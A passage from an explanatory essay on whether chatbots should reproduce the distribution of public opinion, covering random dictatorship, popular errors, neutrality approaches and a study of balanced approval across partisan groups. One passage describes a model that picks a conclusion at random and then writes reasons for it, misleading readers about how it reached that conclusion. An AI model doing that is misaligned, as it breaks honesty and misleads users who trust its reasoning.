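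One solution is to draw a whole person from the population and answer every question as that person would. This takes detailed data, because party labels are a poor guide to a person's views. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in a survey of Americans that views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main divide between liberals and conservatives. The problem mainly affects simulations and long conversations, since drawing a whole person or a single answer makes no difference to someone who asks only one question.

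### Popular errors and harmful views

Suppose 30% of people believe that antibiotics kill viruses. A model whose answers matched public opinion would falsely tell 300,000 of every million people who asked that they do, and some of those people might take antibiotics for a cold.

Sorensen and colleagues partly prevent this with their definitions. They call an answer correct if people can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority from different backgrounds agrees with it. They call it reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. By that last test, the belief about antibiotics could count as reasonable. A developer would therefore have to check first whether the evidence settles a question, and consult public opinion only if it doesn't.

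Many political questions mix facts and values. Economists can study whether lower taxes on the wealthy create jobs, but how much unemployment to risk for higher wages is partly a question of values. When a survey asks for the best way to reduce inequality, people's answers depend on both their beliefs about economics and their priorities. A model that matches the survey results will reproduce people's mistakes about economics along with their priorities.

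A model that matches a population will also express a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) accepts matching for social simulations but warns that in other uses it may amplify existing biases. A developer could match only the views it considers reasonable. If it excluded lower taxes as an answer to the inequality question, for instance, the shares of the other three answers would rise to about 61%, 22% and 17%. But the developer would then be deciding which views the public hears, and matching was supposed to limit that kind of power.

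Counting favourite answers also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Suppose a measure would save 90 people $10 each and cost ten others $1,000 each. If people vote for their own interests, a proportional draw (random dictatorship) will choose the measure 90% of the time, although it costs the group $9,100 overall. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much worse random dictatorship can do in such cases than the choice with the greatest total benefit.

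Losses were limited in the four sets of real preferences studied, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. But in the chatbot data, some people would have been better off if the model had chosen between replies at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising the total benefit while keeping every person above a minimum level. This protects people with a lot to lose but lowers the average benefit somewhat.

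### Luck, sincerity and advice

Under a proportional draw, someone who asks about inequality once has a 10% chance of hearing about lower taxes, and the reply doesn't show that the software drew it at random. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) points out that when a group rarely repeats a decision, cautious people may prefer a guaranteed outcome to a lottery, even if they like the lottery's average result better.

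Organisers of citizens' panels face a similar problem. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains that choosing members by lot represents each group in proportion on average, but not necessarily on any one panel. For example, a panel of ten people drawn from the inequality survey has a 35% chance of including nobody who favours lower taxes. Organisers can prevent this by drawing a fixed number from each group. Fixed numbers wouldn't help chatbot users, because a million randomly drawn answers already come out close to the target, and each user would still get one view by chance.

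Defenders of lotteries could reply that fixed answers depend on luck too. A chatbot that always recommends the minimum wage does so partly because of who its raters happened to be, and every user gets the same answer as a result. A lottery at least gives different users different answers. This is a fair point when comparing two kinds of short answer, but it doesn't justify a lottery when the model has room to mention several views.

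A model that picks its conclusions at random may also mislead people about how it reached them. If it calls basic income the best way to reduce inequality and lists reasons, readers will assume that the reasons led to the conclusion. That assumption is false if the model picked the conclusion first and then wrote the reasons, even if the conclusion is right. Two colleagues who asked the same question could find the model arguing confidently for opposite policies.

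The developer could avoid this by having the model say that people disagree and that it will present one view. But a model that discloses this much might as well include the other views and how much support each has, and then it wouldn't need to pick one at random. Fiction and simulation don't raise the problem, because readers don't take a character's opinion as the model's own conclusion.

Advice is meant to help one person, and Wu and Bodhwani note that matching a population doesn't guarantee a suitable answer for any particular user. When someone tells a pollster that job training is the best way to reduce inequality, they are saying what the government should do. A welder who has just lost her job and asks a chatbot how to earn more needs to know which courses she can take and what they cost.

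The 37.5% figure matters when a model recommends products. Suppose four running shoes would each be the best choice for 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of runners, and the model knows nothing about the person asking. Always recommending the first shoe gives 55% of runners the right one, while recommending each shoe in proportion to those shares gives only 37.5% the right one. Unlike a political minority, runners who need the fourth shoe gain nothing when other people hear about it. The model could do better than either rule by asking about the runner's feet and budget.

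### Can an answer be neutral instead?

Developers could aim for neutral answers rather than representative ones. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that full neutrality is unattainable, because a moderate position is still a position and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even a model that is neutral on average can give a biased answer to a particular question. But some answers are closer to neutral than others, so the researchers propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. The table applies them to the inequality question.

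| Approach | What the user would get |
|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer |
| Avoidance | Related facts, such as the current minimum wage |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable measures |
| Output transparency | One recommendation, with a note about its bias |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer whatever background details come with the question |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer from a model that shares the user's politics |
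| System transparency | An answer from a model with a disclosed overall bias |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different biases |

Fisher and colleagues rate each approach on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control over what they see. None does well on all five, though uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on control. Reasonable pluralism, which is close to Sorensen and colleagues' first aim, can produce long replies and treat weak arguments as equal to strong ones.

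Covering more views doesn't necessarily make an answer neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that viewpoint coverage had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality.

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how people react to an answer. For two opposing groups, they look for a reply that one group couldn't like more without the other liking it less. Among such replies, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval:

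$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' approval scores and 𝒫 is the set of replies that meet the first condition.

They tested the idea on 20 divisive American issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they took ten prompts from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated, and collected eight replies to each prompt. Five were ordinary replies from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and a balanced reply with a short paragraph for each side. Then 7,434 people each rated one reply on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it. On the scale used here, 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means someone agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

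| Reply | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary reply | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On every issue, at least one reply scored above 0.60 with both sides, and the balanced reply best met the definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues. Stray and colleagues call these high rates of approval, although a score of 0.60 is closer to the midpoint than to agreement.

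By their figures, a model that picked one of the two one-sided replies at random, with even odds, would average about 0.61 from each side. The balanced reply scored 0.68 and 0.69, so this rough comparison suggests that both sides would do better with a balanced answer than with a random one-sided one.

On some issues, people approved less of a balanced reply than of one that took their side. Approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

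The definition also depends on how researchers divide people into sides. The study used two sides for each issue, but the inequality question has at least four. By default, the definition gives a side with 10% support as much influence as one with 90%. Stray and colleagues say a developer could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's size, but the developer would then again have to decide which population to count. Because approval isn't evidence of accuracy, the method suits disputes about values, which is what Stray and colleagues chose it for.

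### Where matching makes sense

Matching a population's views makes sense when the user wants to know what that population thinks. A pollster who simulates Californian voters, for example, can check the result against real votes. The simulation should include the voters' common errors and harmful views, because leaving them out would make it less accurate.

A lottery also makes sense when several options are equally good, such as names for a character in a story. Slocum and colleagues mention synonyms. If people don't care which of two words a writer uses, a model has no reason to choose the same one nearly every time. The developer still has to decide whether the odds should match each option's popularity. Suppose three equally good accounting programs have 70%, 25% and 5% of the market. A model that matches their sales will recommend the smallest supplier 5% of the time and will never recommend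 a new supplier with no sales. If it recommended each of the three a third of the time instead, no customer would be worse off.

Users who ask factual questions need the answer that the evidence supports, and users who ask for personal advice need one that suits their situation. Matching a population's views is the wrong aim in both cases, because public opinion is useful only as a clue to those answers.

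The remaining dispute is over how a model should answer contested public questions when it has room for only one answer, as a voice assistant might. Drawing answers in proportion to public opinion would let minority views reach some listeners, but different people would hear different answers. Always giving the most common answer would be consistent, but on inequality it would leave out the views of 45% of the public. A longer reply avoids this choice by including several views, but someone still has to decide which ones to include and in what order.

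People also disagree about which questions lack a settled answer. An economist who thinks the evidence clearly favours job training will see the inequality survey as a record of mistakes that a chatbot shouldn't repeat in any proportion. Someone who thinks the four measures differ mainly in who pays for them will see the views of 45% of the public being left out.
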